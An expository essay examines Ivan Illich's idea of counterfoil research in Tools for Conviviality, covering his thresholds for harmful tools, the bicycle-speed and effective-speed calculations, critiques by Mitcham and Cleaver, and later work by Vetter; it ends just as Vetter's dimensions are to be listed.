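# Ivan Illich's counterfoil research: finding the limits of tools

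## What Illich asked for in 1973

The social critic Ivan Illich (1926–2002) used the term "counterfoil research" for a kind of inquiry he thought industrial societies lacked. Its purpose would be to detect when a tool begins to do more harm than good, and to devise other tools that stay within limits. Illich (1973) gave the idea only a few paragraphs near the end of the third chapter of *Tools for Conviviality*, and one sentence in the fifth. Those paragraphs are hard to follow without the rest of the book, because Illich gives several of their words his own meanings.

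### The book and its setting

Illich, a Catholic priest from Vienna, grew up in Europe, the United States and Puerto Rico. In 1964 he helped to set up the Center for Intercultural Documentation (CIDOC) in Cuernavaca, Mexico, where he directed seminars on alternatives to the institutions of technological societies. According to the profile *Ivan Illich on deschooling, conviviality, and systems*, he became famous in the 1970s through a series of short books about such institutions. The philosopher Carl Mitcham (2023) classifies three of the early books as case studies: *Deschooling Society* (1971) of schools, *Energy and Equity* (1974) of transport and *Medical Nemesis* (1976) of medicine. In his essay, which is named after Illich's *Tools for Conviviality*, Mitcham describes that book as the only general analysis among the early ones.

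The general analysis grew out of the work on schools. By 1970, Illich reports, the CIDOC group had concluded that compulsory schooling could not educate everybody, and that the new ways of mass-marketing education then about to replace it would condition people even more effectively. A society that valued shared learning would therefore have to limit industrial growth. The group then looked at compulsory health insurance and public transport and found that services that grew too large also had destructive side effects, much like those already known from the overproduction of goods, so any limits to growth would have to cover services as well.

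The text went through several drafts. Illich and his colleague Valentina Borremans wrote one in Spanish for a meeting of Chilean socialists and other Latin Americans at CIDOC. Illich presented another at a symposium in Cyprus, and the Paris journal *Esprit* printed it in March 1972 with its critics' replies. He used a third at a Canadian conference on law. The final version came out of a CIDOC seminar in the summer of 1972, and Illich says the seminar's members would recognise their ideas and often their words in it. His biographer David Cayley, in *Illich as Revolutionary*, calls the introduction "oracular", and it does announce an epilogue to the industrial age. But Illich also called the book a progress report and asked for criticism, so it is fairer to read the pages on counterfoil research as work in progress than as a finished method.

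### Tools and conviviality

Illich uses the word "tool" broadly. It covers drills, pots, syringes and brooms, cars and power stations, factories that produce corn flakes or electric current, and systems that produce "education", "health" or "decisions". People designed all of these rationally for a purpose, so a school curriculum or a marriage law is as much a tool as a road network. Illich excludes only things that a culture does not regard as open to rational redesign, such as its basic foods.

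This lets Illich ask the same question about a hospital and a highway, but Mitcham objects that material objects and social institutions need different kinds of analysis. Analyzing a machine involves looking at the energy that goes in and the means of controlling it, while analyzing an institution involves looking at the number of people interacting and the bureaucratic chain of command. If Mitcham is right, research on "tools" in Illich's sense would need several methods, and Illich names only one.

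Illich had more trouble with the word "convivial", because he knew that in English it suggested tipsy good cheer, and friends advised him against it. He kept it partly because the discussion had begun with its Spanish cognate. The French edition (1973), on which Luce Giard and Vincent Bardet worked with him, is titled *La Convivialité*. He used the word in a more austere sense, for a society in which modern technologies serve "politically interrelated individuals rather than managers" and people give up enjoyments that damage their relations with each other.

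"Convivial" has a fairly checkable meaning when applied to a tool. Anybody can use a convivial tool easily, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose of their own, without getting in anyone else's way. Nobody needs a certificate to use it, and nobody has to use it. The telephone of 1973 met these conditions because anyone with a coin could call anyone else, and no official could decide what they said. Illich calls the library, at its best, the prototype of a convivial tool, though he thought that actual libraries were losing this quality. The New York Public Library had become so expensive to run that it opened only from ten to six on weekdays and for part of Saturday, hours that suited readers whose grants let them stay away from work and school. He counts networks of multilane highways and compulsory school systems as destructive whoever owns them, whether stockholders, the state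 or a workers' commune.

Illich maintains that whether a tool is convivial does not depend on how advanced it is. His examples of convivial tools include the telephone, the post and a Mexican village market. Mitcham is not persuaded, and thinks the argument as a whole implies that traditional tools are inherently more convivial than modern machines. This doubt seems justified, but it matters less than one might expect because Illich did not want a society of convivial tools only. He would allow some schools, some fast trains between cities and even television, provided that none of them became compulsory for everybody in practice. He wanted a balance between tools that create the demands they satisfy and tools that help people pursue their own ends, so research that serves this balance cannot simply sort tools into good and bad.

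### The research that Illich wanted to turn around

Illich defines counterfoil research in the part of chapter III headed "Frustration". He has already described five ways in which overgrown tools upset the balance of human life, from environmental damage to the loss of tradition. He then says that research is "overwhelmingly concentrated" in two directions.

One is research and development, aimed at "breakthroughs to the better production of better wares". Earlier in the book he describes teams that remove small inefficiencies holding up the growth of a production process, and whose results are then heralded as costly breakthroughs in the public interest. The other is general systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a large system affect one another. He describes this analysis as "protecting man for further consumption".

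Illich does not explain that last phrase, but his remarks on consumer protection probably show what he meant. Drivers who organise to get safer cars and wider roads succeed, but they also make society more dependent on cars, which leaves anyone who would rather walk worse off. In the final chapter he imagines technocrats who limit growth in every dimension to just short of utter destruction, so as to keep industrial output as high as people can endure. Research to set such limits would protect people only as consumers.

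Illich's proposal came from a broader complaint about research. He thought that the typical response of the 1960s to failing institutions had been to give them more of everything, including research. He cites the editor-in-chief of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who blamed most present problems on badly applied new knowledge and concluded that more knowledge was the remedy. To Illich this was like treating bad management with more management, or polluted rivers with costlier detergents. He also thought it was harmful in itself, because people who rely on experts to produce their knowledge stop trusting their own judgement.

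Illich asks for more research, but he rejects the assumption that research exists to serve industrial development. He argues that scientific discoveries have at least two opposite uses. People can use them to specialise functions and centralise power, or to widen what each person can do. The same limited resources could bring the colour image of one performer to millions of viewers, or give many people free access to the records of their choice. He warns against rejecting all machines "as if they were works of the devil". His convivial society has room for leisurely science, even for a bevatron (a large particle accelerator). His model of a modern convivial tool is the contraceptive, which puts science into a form that any reasonably careful person can handle.

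Illich therefore wanted future research to go in the "opposite direction": "let us call it counterfoil research". He never explains the word, so its meaning has to be inferred. He had already used the phrase in *Deschooling Society*, where he asked for "counterfoil research to current futurology", futurology being the forecasting of social and technical change. The "to" suggests a counterpart or counterweight, which fits his 1973 call for a change of direction. In ordinary English a counterfoil is the stub that stays in the chequebook as a record of a payment, but nothing in the text supports reading the term as a reference to hidden costs.

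### Two tasks

Counterfoil research is to provide guidelines for detecting the "incipient stages of murderous logic in a tool". The word "incipient" matters because Illich believed that people generally discover a tool's control over them too late, when roads, schools or hospitals have already shaped both their surroundings and their imagination. He uses "logic" to mean what a tool requires of people once they have to fit themselves to it. "Murderous" is polemical, but it also fits his description of tools that become first man's master and finally his executioner. Researchers are to supply the guidelines, while the decision about a tool belongs to politics.

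Illich's discussion of housing illustrates what such detection might find, although he does not call it counterfoil research. He reports that 32 percent of the one-family homes in Massachusetts were self-built in 1945, with the owners either doing the work or taking full responsibility for it. By 1970 the figure was 11 percent. The tools and materials for building one's own house had improved, but unions, building codes, mortgage rules and markets had made it harder. Mexico launched a programme to house all its workers and began by setting standards to protect buyers. People building in their spare time could not meet those standards, and 80 percent of the population had a total income below the real rent of an industrially built home. Illich gives no source for these figures, so they are more useful as an illustration of the inquiry than as findings.

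The other task is to devise tools and tool systems that "optimize the balance of life" and so give everyone the most liberty. Optimizing this balance rules out maximizing one good at the expense of the rest. One example of a tool system is a network of bicycles, pushcarts and three-wheeled rickshaws with its own roads, repair stations and perhaps roofs over the lanes. For housing, Illich proposes guaranteeing everyone some space, water, basic building elements, tools such as power drills and mechanised pushcarts, and probably a little credit.

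Illich intended these only as sketches. He says he does not want to write an engineering manual, and that his subject is "negative design criteria", rules for what to exclude. According to Mitcham, Illich "does not just call for the initiation of counterfoil research, he does it". That is true of detection, which fills most of chapter III, but much less true of devising. Mitcham points to this gap when he comments on Illich's debt to John Stuart Mill, who held that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. A rule against making one kind of thing is not an instruction to make another, so someone could know exactly which tools destroy liberty and still not know what to build.

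### A "dimensional analysis"

Illich adds that counterfoil research is neither a new branch of science nor an interdisciplinary project. This is consistent with his earlier listing of "costly interdisciplinary research" among the ways of answering a failure with more of the same. When he redefined the term in 1980 in *Rain*, a magazine of the appropriate-technology movement, he still maintained that it was not a new branch of science.

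Illich describes counterfoil research as "the dimensional analysis of the relationship of man to his tools". Physicists and engineers use dimensional analysis to check that both sides of an equation reduce to the same combination of mass, length and time, and they can often tell from the units alone what form a law must take. For instance, the time a pendulum takes to swing must vary with the square root of the ratio of its length to the strength of gravity, because no other combination of those two quantities yields a time.

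Illich borrows some of the vocabulary of dimensional analysis, and at one point speaks of a "dimensionless set of factors", but he sets up no equations. His dimensions are distance, time, population and energy, the respects in which a tool can be too big for the people who live with it. Each social setting, from the household to the state, has sizes that suit it, and Illich asks whether a tool goes far beyond them. He wants to find the major variables that can upset the balance of life. People must then decide, through a political process, which of these variables they can control.

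### Public duties and the coming crisis

A few pages later Illich says the work should begin with the rising harm done by each further unit of growth, then move on to institutions that would favour convivial production. He expected resistance, and compared growth to heroin, whose addicts pay more and more for less and less satisfaction and lose their sense of what is worth paying for.

This is partly why the research has to be public. Researchers must "clarify and dramatize" people's relationship to their tools. They should keep people aware of the resources available and the consequences of using them in different ways, and alert them to any trend that threatens one of the major balances. They should also find out whom such a trend hurts first and help those people recognise themselves as a group. When groups with otherwise conflicting interests are losing the same freedom, the researchers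 should point that out.

Illich's example of such an alliance is the opposition to schools. Some voters have no children and resent the tax, some want to send their children to parochial schools, and others think that compulsion harms the young. They could form a majority without sharing an ideology. In normal times, he concedes, they would only limit the schools' reach and so make them more secure.

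These duties go well beyond what most people would call research. Illich includes them because he thinks the ultimate obstacle to change is political myth, above all the belief that an unbeatable majority wants growth, rather than a lack of information about which limits society needs. If he is right, findings that stay in a journal would achieve little. But the same people would then both measure the harm and dramatise it, and Illich does not discuss how they should keep the campaign from biasing their measurements.

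The last duty was to prepare for a crash. Illich expected growth to "grind to a halt" when several major institutions failed together and people suddenly lost confidence in all of them, much as the Wall Street crash had set off the Depression. This would be an occasion for choice rather than plain catastrophe only if some people could already explain in ordinary language what was happening, what they wanted and what they could do without. He thought such people existed but were scattered, and that public counterfoil research could make them "more cohesive and self-conscious" before the crash. He did not mean a party, a church or a new kind of expert, and he warned that a party which took power to manage the crisis would make the catastrophe irreversible. He declined to predict what would set off the crash, but thought it folly not to expect it "in the very near future".

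## How to find the point where a tool turns harmful

Illich only outlines a method for detecting harm. The researcher first chooses a social setting, of which Illich lists five: the primary group (such as a family), the production unit, the city, the state and humanity as a whole. The researcher then looks for tools that need space, time or energy "much beyond the order" of the setting's natural scales, the sizes that suit it. "Order" presumably means order of magnitude. If so, the method can detect only large mismatches.

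Illich never takes one setting through all these steps, but his account of Mexican transport comes close. In the 1930s Mexico linked its villages by dirt roads, and heavy trucks travelled them at well under twenty miles per hour. The trucks could not compete with walking over short distances, but a farmer could now ride to a distant market with his pig. After 1945 the money went into highways between a few large centres. The old trucks were left to serve the mountains, and the farmer had to take a bus without his pig or sell the pig to a meat merchant's driver. In the method's terms, the setting is the village and the natural scale is the distance that people and animals can cover on a trip to market. The slow truck extended that distance, while the highway served journeys on a different scale.

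In *Energy and Equity*, an essay first printed in *Le Monde*, Illich (1973) divided counterfoil research on energy into three steps. First, people must accept in theory that energy use per head needs a limit. Researchers then locate the range in which the critical amount might lie. Finally, each community decides how much inequality and hurry it will put up with in exchange for powerful machines. Illich wrote that he kept the name because such research "runs counter" to what experts do for institutions, which supports reading "counterfoil" as a counterweight.

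### Watersheds and ranges

Illich uses the history of medicine to explain the turning points in a tool's growth. He dates medicine's first watershed to 1913, the year from about which a patient with one of the standard diseases had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. Clean water reduced infant deaths from diarrhoea and quinine controlled malaria, and anyone could verify these benefits. The second watershed came around 1955, when it became evident that medicine was itself creating diseases. Illich mentions drug-resistant microbes and genetic damage from X-rays before birth, and he thought doctors were putting more and more effort into prolonging sick life.

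Illich describes the second watershed by the effect of each further step of growth. Medicine approached it when additional professional care improved most people's physical well-being less and less. Medicine passed it when marginal disutility rose, so that each addition meant more suffering for more people. In an invented example, one new clinic helps 100 patients and harms 10, the next helps 50 and harms 30, and a third helps 20 and harms 40. The third clinic lies beyond the watershed, although the three together still help about twice as many people as they harm. A tool past its second watershed may therefore still be worth having, even though expanding it does more harm than good.

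Illich also says that tools have an optimal, a tolerable and a negative range, but he does not define them. Judging by the surrounding text, a tool serves its purpose in the optimal range, begins to defeat that purpose in the tolerable range without yet endangering life or society, and endangers both in the negative range. On this reading, the second watershed marks the end of the optimal range.

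### Six threats

Illich names six balances that a tool can upset when it grows too far. He insists that people must preserve all six, so a tool that upsets only one can still be harmful.

Biological degradation is damage to the physical environment. Car traffic in Mexico City grew steadily for years while the sky stayed clear, and then within a couple of years the smog became worse than in Los Angeles. Illich thought biological degradation was the most visible of the threats and worried that people would ignore the others. A society that cared only about the environment might let a central bureaucracy regulate everyone's consumption and even their reproduction.

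An ordinary monopoly restricts the choice of brand. If Coca-Cola took over the soft-drink market in Nicaragua, thirsty people could still drink water or beer. A radical monopoly makes one type of product the only way to meet a need, so people can no longer meet it by their own means. In Los Angeles, cars had practically ruled out getting about on foot or by bicycle. They had also created some of the distance they covered, because highways separated neighbourhoods. Illich saw that Mexican undertakers were forming a radical monopoly too. A generation earlier, families had handled everything about a death except digging the grave and blessing the body. When funeral homes opened in the big cities, they had trouble finding customers. In the 1960s they gained control of new cemeteries and sold complete funeral packages, and by the time Illich wrote, legislators were making their services compulsory.

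Overprogramming upsets the balance between what people learn by living and what others have to teach them. When Venezuela and Brazil moved people from self-built settlements into high-rise blocks, the new homes created a need for instruction that the old ones had not. The police first had to dislodge the residents, and social workers then had to teach them that they could not raise pigs on eleventh-floor balconies or grow beans in the bathtub.

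Polarization means that power concentrates in fewer hands as tools grow. On a Guatemalan building site, only the engineer had an air-conditioned trailer, and only his time seemed valuable enough to justify flying him to the capital. Illich does not think higher pay for the labourers would solve this, because the engineer would still control the machines.

Obsolescence becomes a threat when change comes too fast for tradition to guide anyone. It starts with small things, such as Ford no longer supplying parts for its 1955 model. But law works by comparing new cases with earlier ones, which no longer help if circumstances change fast enough. Experts then decide what ordinary people used to judge for themselves.

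A tool frustrates its users when they give it more time and effort than it returns but cannot stop using it. Illich argues that this test rules out tools at a much lower level of power than the other five, because a tool can waste its users' time long before it destroys their surroundings or their liberty. Protecting the environment would rule out supersonic aircraft, avoiding polarization could rule out air travel, and preventing radical monopoly could rule out cars. Preventing frustration might rule out even fast public transport. Since this last test depends on how people value their time, Illich leaves its limit to political choice.

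### Commuting at bicycle speed

The frustration test produced Illich's most specific claim. He writes that commuter transport brings negative returns when it allows speeds much above those of a bicycle "anywhere in the system". The average person then spends more time each month on travel, including traffic jams, waits for connections, recovery from accidents and the work needed to pay for it. Fast private vehicles are expensive, and fast public ones tend to be large and run infrequently or on few routes. In *Energy and Equity* Illich put the threshold at 15 miles per hour and added that above a critical speed nobody can save time without making someone else lose it.

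He supported the claim with an estimate that became famous. The typical American man, he wrote, spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including driving it, parking it and earning the money for it. He travelled 7,500 miles in that time, which is less than five miles per hour, or about walking speed. Illich gives no source or breakdown for the 1,600 hours, and he admits in the same essay that there was little research on how vehicles affect people's use of time.

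The French engineer and philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a friend of Illich's, made a proper calculation with Y. Debouverie in 1974. Dupuy summarised it in an appendix to the 1975 French edition of Illich's *Énergie et équité*. They added up a car's yearly costs, from the purchase and the driving licence to fuel, repairs and fines, and divided the sum by the owner's hourly income to get the hours of work the car required. To these they added the hours spent travelling and on other chores, such as maintenance, and then divided the yearly distance by the total hours. Dupuy called the result "generalised speed", usually known in English as effective speed. The results for 1967, in kilometres per hour, were as follows:

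| Traveller | Bicycle | Citroën 2CV | Simca 1301 | Citroën DS 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager, Paris | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Office worker, medium-sized town | 13 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Semi-skilled worker, medium-sized town | 13 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Farm worker, rural district | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The bicycle was at least as fast as the car in every case, and the car did worse the more expensive it was and the poorer its owner. A foreman who drove his Peugeot 404 for 15,500 kilometres a year spent 1,550 hours on it, or more than four hours a day. Dupuy and the architect Jean Robert later developed the argument in two books, *La Trahison de l'opulence* (1976) and *Les Chronophages*.

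Dupuy's calculation treats an hour of work and an hour of travel as interchangeable. He conceded that in the short run they are not, and he did not conclude that drivers should all switch to bicycles. He imagined a driver who works three and a half hours a day to pay for half an hour of driving. A cyclist covering the same distance might ride for three hours and work for half an hour, saving half an hour overall. Dupuy thought that nobody would tolerate such a day, and that people would instead change where they lived and worked. In his view, the car hides the absurdity of the distances by turning most of the travel time into working time.

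### The formula and what it leaves out

The French economist Frédéric Héran (2014), in *Automobile versus bicyclette*, reduced Dupuy's method to a formula. Each mile takes 1/v hours to travel, where v is the average speed in miles per hour. If the mile costs c dollars and the traveller earns w dollars an hour, it also takes c/w hours of work. Effective speed is one mile divided by the sum of these times:

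effective speed = 1 / (1/v + c/w)

The following example uses invented numbers, with all speeds in miles per hour.

| Vehicle | Effective speed at an $8 wage | Effective speed at a $20 wage |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle: 10 mph, $0.10 a mile | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| Slower car: 30 mph, $0.70 a mile | 8.3 | 14.6 |
| Faster car: 60 mph, $1.10 a mile | 6.5 | 14.0 |

This example has a critical speed, but it depends on what people earn. For the low earner, at $8 an hour, the bicycle is the fastest of the three, as in Dupuy's table, but at $20 an hour both cars beat it easily. The slower car becomes faster than the bicycle at a wage of $9, and the faster car becomes faster than the slower one at $24. If the cost per mile rises linearly with speed, along the line through the two cars, the best speed for a driver is about 24 mph at the $8 wage and 39 mph at the $20 wage.

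The turning point exists only because the example assumes that faster cars cost more per mile. Héran shows that with a fixed cost per mile, driving faster always raises effective speed, but by less and less as it approaches a ceiling of w/c, the hourly wage divided by the cost per mile. He also thinks Debouverie and Dupuy overstated the cost of driving. They took their figures from a motoring magazine that assumed new cars, and estimates based on what French households spend are about a third lower. By his reckoning, the car's effective speed in France rose from 14.4 km/h in 1967 to 22.6 km/h in 2012, mainly because real hourly wages grew by about 150 percent. The bicycle's rose only from 12.2 to 13.0 km/h.

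The comparison is closer in Australia, according to figures that Paul Tranter calculated in 2004 and Héran reproduces in a second paper, *About the effective speed of transport modes*. The bicycle and an average car both had an effective speed of 18.1 km/h, while a small economy car reached 23.1 km/h and a large off-road vehicle only 12.8 km/h.

The formula leaves out the distance travelled, so it misses what Illich thought was the worst effect of speed. Suppose someone in the invented example earns $20 an hour and cycles ten miles a day. This takes about an hour and three minutes, including the time spent working to pay for it. If shops and jobs move away and the same person now has to drive thirty miles a day in the slower car, the total rises to about two hours and three minutes. Travel takes an hour more each day, even though effective speed has gone up by half.

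It also leaves out harm to others. A car at 50 km/h carries about 150 times the kinetic energy of a cyclist at 15 km/h, and accidents, noise and the space needed for safe braking all increase with speed. When Héran counts these harms, effective speed reaches an optimum instead of rising indefinitely. He estimates this optimum at around 30 km/h (19 mph) in towns.

### How well the thresholds hold up

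Illich offers no data for his claim that the critical speed varies only within a very narrow range. Neither his 1,600 hours nor Dupuy's table can establish it, because they compare vehicles, whereas the claim is about how a few faster vehicles affect everybody's time. Testing it would mean comparing similar communities with different top speeds. The best defence of Illich is that he needed only an order of magnitude, and that Héran's 30 km/h is close to his 15 mph. But Héran's figure depends on harm to other people rather than on time lost by commuters, and Héran concedes that an exact optimum for towns is practically impossible to calculate.

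Research on travel time gives Illich mixed support. Héran cites a 1973 finding by J. Zahavi, which he considers still broadly valid, that people spend about an hour a day travelling however transport develops. If so, faster vehicles have let people travel further in the same time. The economist Yves Crozet (2017) likewise attributes the long growth in distances to faster means of transport replacing slower ones. Whether this extra distance is a gain depends on whether people wanted to travel it. Héran's figures imply that a French driver worked about 2.2 minutes to pay for each kilometre in 1967 and about 1.2 minutes in 2012, so anyone who drove twice as far in 2012 worked about as long to pay for it as before. For such a driver, the gain in wages went into driving further, much as Illich would have expected.

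Illich's date for medicine's second watershed, 1955, is harder to defend. Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from just under 70 years in 1955 to almost 79 in 2019. Age-adjusted deaths from heart disease fell by more than half, and better treatment accounts for a substantial part of that fall. Illich says his argument does not strictly require the dates 1913 and 1955, and he credits most of the earlier decline in mortality to sanitation, agriculture and general attitudes rather than to doctors. Overall health can also improve while some additional treatment does harm, as in the example of the three clinics. Yet Illich also says society has no quantitative standards for adding up the loneliness, illusion and prolonged suffering that medicine causes. If he is right, nobody can show from the record that medicine passed its second watershed, or when.

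Illich was wrong about food. In the second chapter he wrote that population growth and the failure of the green revolution, the spread of high-yield crops, guaranteed that "feeding people now will escalate starvation by 1985". By 1985 grain harvests had grown faster than population, and the share of people in poor countries who went hungry had fallen. Ethiopia suffered a famine between 1983 and 1985, but drought, war and government policy caused it. In his defence, Illich made the forecast in passing and did not base it on an analysis of natural scales. It still matters for judging the method, because a false alarm can do as much harm as a missed one. Anyone who had acted on this forecast would have withheld food from hungry people.

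Illich himself raises another difficulty for counterfoil research, which is supposed to detect harm in its early stages. He writes that radical monopoly "is generally discovered only when it is too late", and that people can anticipate the threat but cannot define an intolerable monopoly in advance. The best answer is that he was describing societies in which nobody was looking for it. His undertakers gave clear warning signs, since they took control of the cemeteries before the law made their services compulsory. A country that still has its footpaths and canals can also learn from one that has lost them.

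Discovering the limit late may also be less final than Illich feared. Héran reports that bicycles' share of trips rose from 2 percent in 1974 to 13 percent in 2008 in Berlin, which introduced 30 km/h zones across much of the city. Berlin was also reunified in those years, so the speed limits may not explain all of the change, but cars' dominance of its streets did weaken long after it was established.

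## Who sets the limits, and what research followed

If researchers showed that commuting in a city takes longer once vehicles exceed 15 miles per hour, the city would still have to decide whether to impose that limit, a higher one or none. Illich leaves this decision to citizens and distinguishes two kinds of limit they might set.

A barrier is a limit beyond which a tool threatens survival, so every society has to respect it. A boundary is a narrower limit that a community chooses for the sake of the life its members prefer. A ban on a pesticide that poisons the groundwater would respect a barrier, while a ban on cars in an old town whose residents want quiet streets would set a boundary. Illich meant more than physical survival, since he thought that losing language, law and myth could destroy people as surely as smog. Five of his six threats therefore seem to involve barriers, and only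 the sixth, frustration, seems to involve boundaries. Illich is careless with the two words, however, writing of "boundaries of doom" and "the barrier of bicycle velocity".

Illich expected people to agree on barriers fairly easily, because a majority could say what abuse it would tolerate from a minority and what damage it wanted to spare its children. This was optimistic, as carbon dioxide emissions kept rising for decades while governments met to limit them. But he thought only a political process could settle boundaries, and that two communities with the same facts might choose differently.

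### Why experts should not decide

Illich says measurements may suggest that a tool threatens one of the balances of life, but only a majority of prudent people, judging by everyday evidence, can determine how far to limit it. He would not leave this to experts, because they do not represent ordinary people and because "closed peer groups cannot be entrusted with self-restraint in furthering their expert knowledge". He presumably means that a profession has an interest in the growth of its own work. He also argues that no expert can find out by experiment what people will tolerate. Nazi doctors learned how long the average person could survive torture, but this did not show what anyone would accept.

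The argument about tolerance is the strongest, because it would apply even to honest and disinterested experts. But it supports lay control of boundaries much better than lay control of barriers, since a community may be willing to tolerate a level of pollution that will kill it.

Illich predicted that experts would set standards just below the level at which people complain too loudly. He was even more afraid of the technocrats he describes in his final chapter, who hold growth just short of disaster. He thought frightened citizens might well put them in charge. The main remaining obstacle to growth would then be how much people could tolerate, and engineers would try to change people.

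Lay judgment still needs the expertise that Illich distrusts. In one of his own examples, doctors themselves needed time to recognise the diseases that medicine was creating, so patients could hardly have noticed them sooner. Illich accepts that science can clarify such things. Yet he also dismisses expert testimony in courts and parliaments as "scientific hearsay", and Cayley explains that courts would once have excluded or bracketed such evidence. A community that refused to hear it would miss any harm it could not see for itself. The best answer, which Illich does not spell out, is to treat expert evidence as a trial does, with each side questioning the other's experts in front of people who belong to neither profession. The community could then use the evidence without handing over the verdict, though someone must first have looked for the damage.

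### Language, law and majorities

People can vote on a limit only if they can first ask for one, and Illich thought industrial societies had made it hard to ask. People had come to say "I want to get an education" instead of "I want to learn", and "I need transportation" instead of "I want to walk". Someone who talks like this is asking for a share of a product, and other people want their shares too. But one person can have the right to walk without leaving less of it for others. Illich offers no evidence that grammar has such large political effects, though it seems plausible that a campaign for "better transportation" will rarely end in a lower speed limit.

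Illich's main instrument for setting limits was the law. He thought that existing laws favoured growth, but that the procedure for making and applying them could be used to limit it. He notes that most constitutions don't prevent a legislature from setting upper limits on productivity, professional monopoly or efficiency. He took Anglo-American common law as his example because it is continuous and adversarial. It is continuous because each decision guides how courts decide similar cases later. It is adversarial because the parties argue for their own interests before a judge who should have no stake in the result. A resident can therefore face a highway authority as a legal equal. Illich wanted this procedure used in conflicts between people and corporations or state agencies, and saw no need for more lawsuits between individuals.

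Illich admitted that most judges and lawyers shared society's faith in growth. A lawyer who argued for limits would probably lose, but could use "the courtroom drama" to make the point in public. He did not think every citizen had to become a lawyer. Mediation and arbitration could give ordinary people a larger role, and any experts still needed would not require law degrees or a closed profession.

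Passing a limit also takes a majority, but Illich did not want a movement against growth in general. He thought an organised anti-growth elite would only give more power to the bureaucrats who manage industrial output. A majority for one particular limit can consist of people who agree on little else, such as the various opponents of schools. Such an alliance may break up after the vote, but Illich wanted the limits to stay fairly constant for a long time, and he warned that managers would always come back with promises of better service. He probably counted on the continuity of law to keep a limit in place without the alliance.

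### Cleaver's objections

The Marxist economist Harry Cleaver, in *Industrialism or Capitalism?* (1987), calls this faith in legal procedure "pure assertion". Illich would never propose to keep the structure of a multinational corporation and change only its aims, because he thinks the structure itself does harm. Cleaver sees no reason to treat courts and legislatures differently. Illich would reply that legal procedure, like language, belongs to everybody and that misuse cannot wholly corrupt it, but he gives no evidence for this. Berlin's 30 km/h zones are better support because they show that existing law can limit a tool, though not that it can change the direction of a whole society, as Illich hoped.

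Cleaver mainly objects that Illich blames industry for what capitalism does. By capitalism he means a system that controls people by making them work endlessly, and he thinks the Soviet Union had it too. Industry is only one of its forms. After the American Civil War, landowners used debt to make freed slaves work long hours as sharecroppers, without any factories. Peasants with traditional tools can also be exploited, and studying their tools would reveal nothing wrong. Nor would studying tools explain why harmful machines spread. Cleaver argues that employers chose machines because machines do not talk back or go on strike.

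Illich's usual answer to Marxists is that ownership doesn't matter, because nobody can really own a tool that nobody can control. This does not answer Cleaver, who does not define capitalism by ownership either. A better reply is that some of the harm would outlast capitalism, since a motorway would still cut a neighbourhood in two even if all the drivers were going to see friends.

Cleaver suggests that durable, clean cars that people shared and kept out of city centres would be a quite different social institution from today's car. Illich could agree, because his "tools" include rules, and a car pool with strict rules is a different tool from a private car. But Cleaver is right that something is missing from counterfoil research. It is supposed to find out whom a tool hurts, but Illich's list of its tasks leaves out finding who profits from the tool and will therefore fight a limit.

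People in the degrowth movement, which wants rich economies to produce and consume less, still argue about this distinction. In a 2025 interview with the German researcher Andrea Vetter, the innovation scholar Mario Pansera said that many in the movement equate capitalism with industrial production.

### Limits and competitors

Illich recognizes that a community that limits its tools may lose out to one that does not. He asks what Peru's military would lose if the whole country kept to 20 miles per hour, and recommends simulation studies of such policies, but does not answer the question. On the last page of the book he argues that an army strong enough to protect a convivial society would ruin that society. People would have to defend themselves with tools they controlled, and invaders could "poison or maim but never conquer" them.

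He published this in the last years of the Vietnam War, which may have made it sound more plausible. But his own later work counts against it. In the magazine *Rain*, Illich (1980) described how absolute monarchs and nation states waged war on ordinary Europeans' ways of providing for themselves, and largely won. Those Europeans had not deliberately chosen limits, but it is hard to see why doing so would have protected them from an army.

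The objection about economic competition is easier to answer. Illich mentions in passing that communities could use law to negotiate worldwide bans, which would put competitors under the same limit. A community that provides more for itself also has less to lose when others produce more cheaply. The *Rain* article focused on this second reply.

### The 1980 version

In the article, Illich uses "science" for research into the nature of things and "technology" for research into decisions about their use. Research and development applies science to raising productivity, while counterfoil research applies it to "increased independence from the market". He thought poor countries had the most to gain, because many people there still provided for themselves and could do so better with modern methods. He believed they could then avoid paying for the final upheavals of industry in rich countries.

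*Rain* described three ways counterfoil research differs from research and development. Its objective is to replace bought goods and services with things people do for themselves. Its method is to ask whether a particular small group is satisfied, rather than whether a device performs to specification. For example, a firm developing a water pump tests the flow and the cost, while a village doing counterfoil research would ask whether its members were better off using the pump. The researchers are usually self-taught in the subject, whatever their academic training.

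Illich calls counterfoil research a radically new form of technology but not a new form of science, because it takes its data from ordinary science and uses them for a different purpose. He warns that technical experts always hamper such research, and usually corrupt it, when they succeed in "foisting" their services on it. His complaint must be about experts taking over rather than scientists taking part, since he says that some of the authors he admired felt quite at home in universities. He also saw counterfoil research as a complement to research and development, although he thought that only one side understood this.

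His evidence that such research existed was the *Guide to Convivial Tools* by Valentina Borremans, the librarian who had founded CIDOC. Connexions lists it as a 112-page special report of *Library Journal*, published by R.R. Bowker in 1979. It covers about 450 reference works, such as bibliographies, abstracting services and reports on meetings. Illich looked for these works in a dozen large libraries and rarely found more than a few. One of these works was a two-volume bibliography of small windmills by a retired director of a national laboratory. Neither Oxford's Bodleian Library nor the US Department of Energy could give him any trace of it. Librarians told him they had not heard of such works, could not get them through the book trade or did not know where to shelve them.

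Illich concluded that people who need 450 reference books to keep track of each other's work are no longer marginal. The number does show that many people were active. Cayley adds other signs of a movement, including the *Whole Earth Catalog* of 1968 and *Growing Without Schooling*, a journal from 1977 in which homeschooling families compared experiences. But neither the number of books nor their absence from libraries shows that the tools worked or made anyone less dependent on the market.

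This version of counterfoil research largely drops the detection of thresholds. Illich writes that he and others had "defined" it as inquiry into modern alternatives to lives full of commodities, which covers only the second of his two tasks from 1973. He does not discuss natural scales or a second watershed in the article, or explain the change. The new method could not easily detect thresholds either, because users' satisfaction with a tool cannot reveal the harm it does to others, and that harm was a large part of what Illich had wanted to detect. A village might be delighted with its improved wood stoves while stripping the hillside above the next village.

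### Vetter's matrix

Vetter made the most systematic attempt to turn Illich's criteria into something groups can use. According to the P2P Foundation Wiki's summary of her 2018 article, *Matrix of Convivial Technology*, she studied degrowth-oriented groups in Germany that were developing technologies such as open-source cargo bikes and composting toilets. She condensed the values that guided them into five dimensions. In *Technology assessment in 'imperialist ruins'?* (2025), Kastenhofer, Schwarz and colleagues, including Vetter, explain the dimensions roughly as follows.

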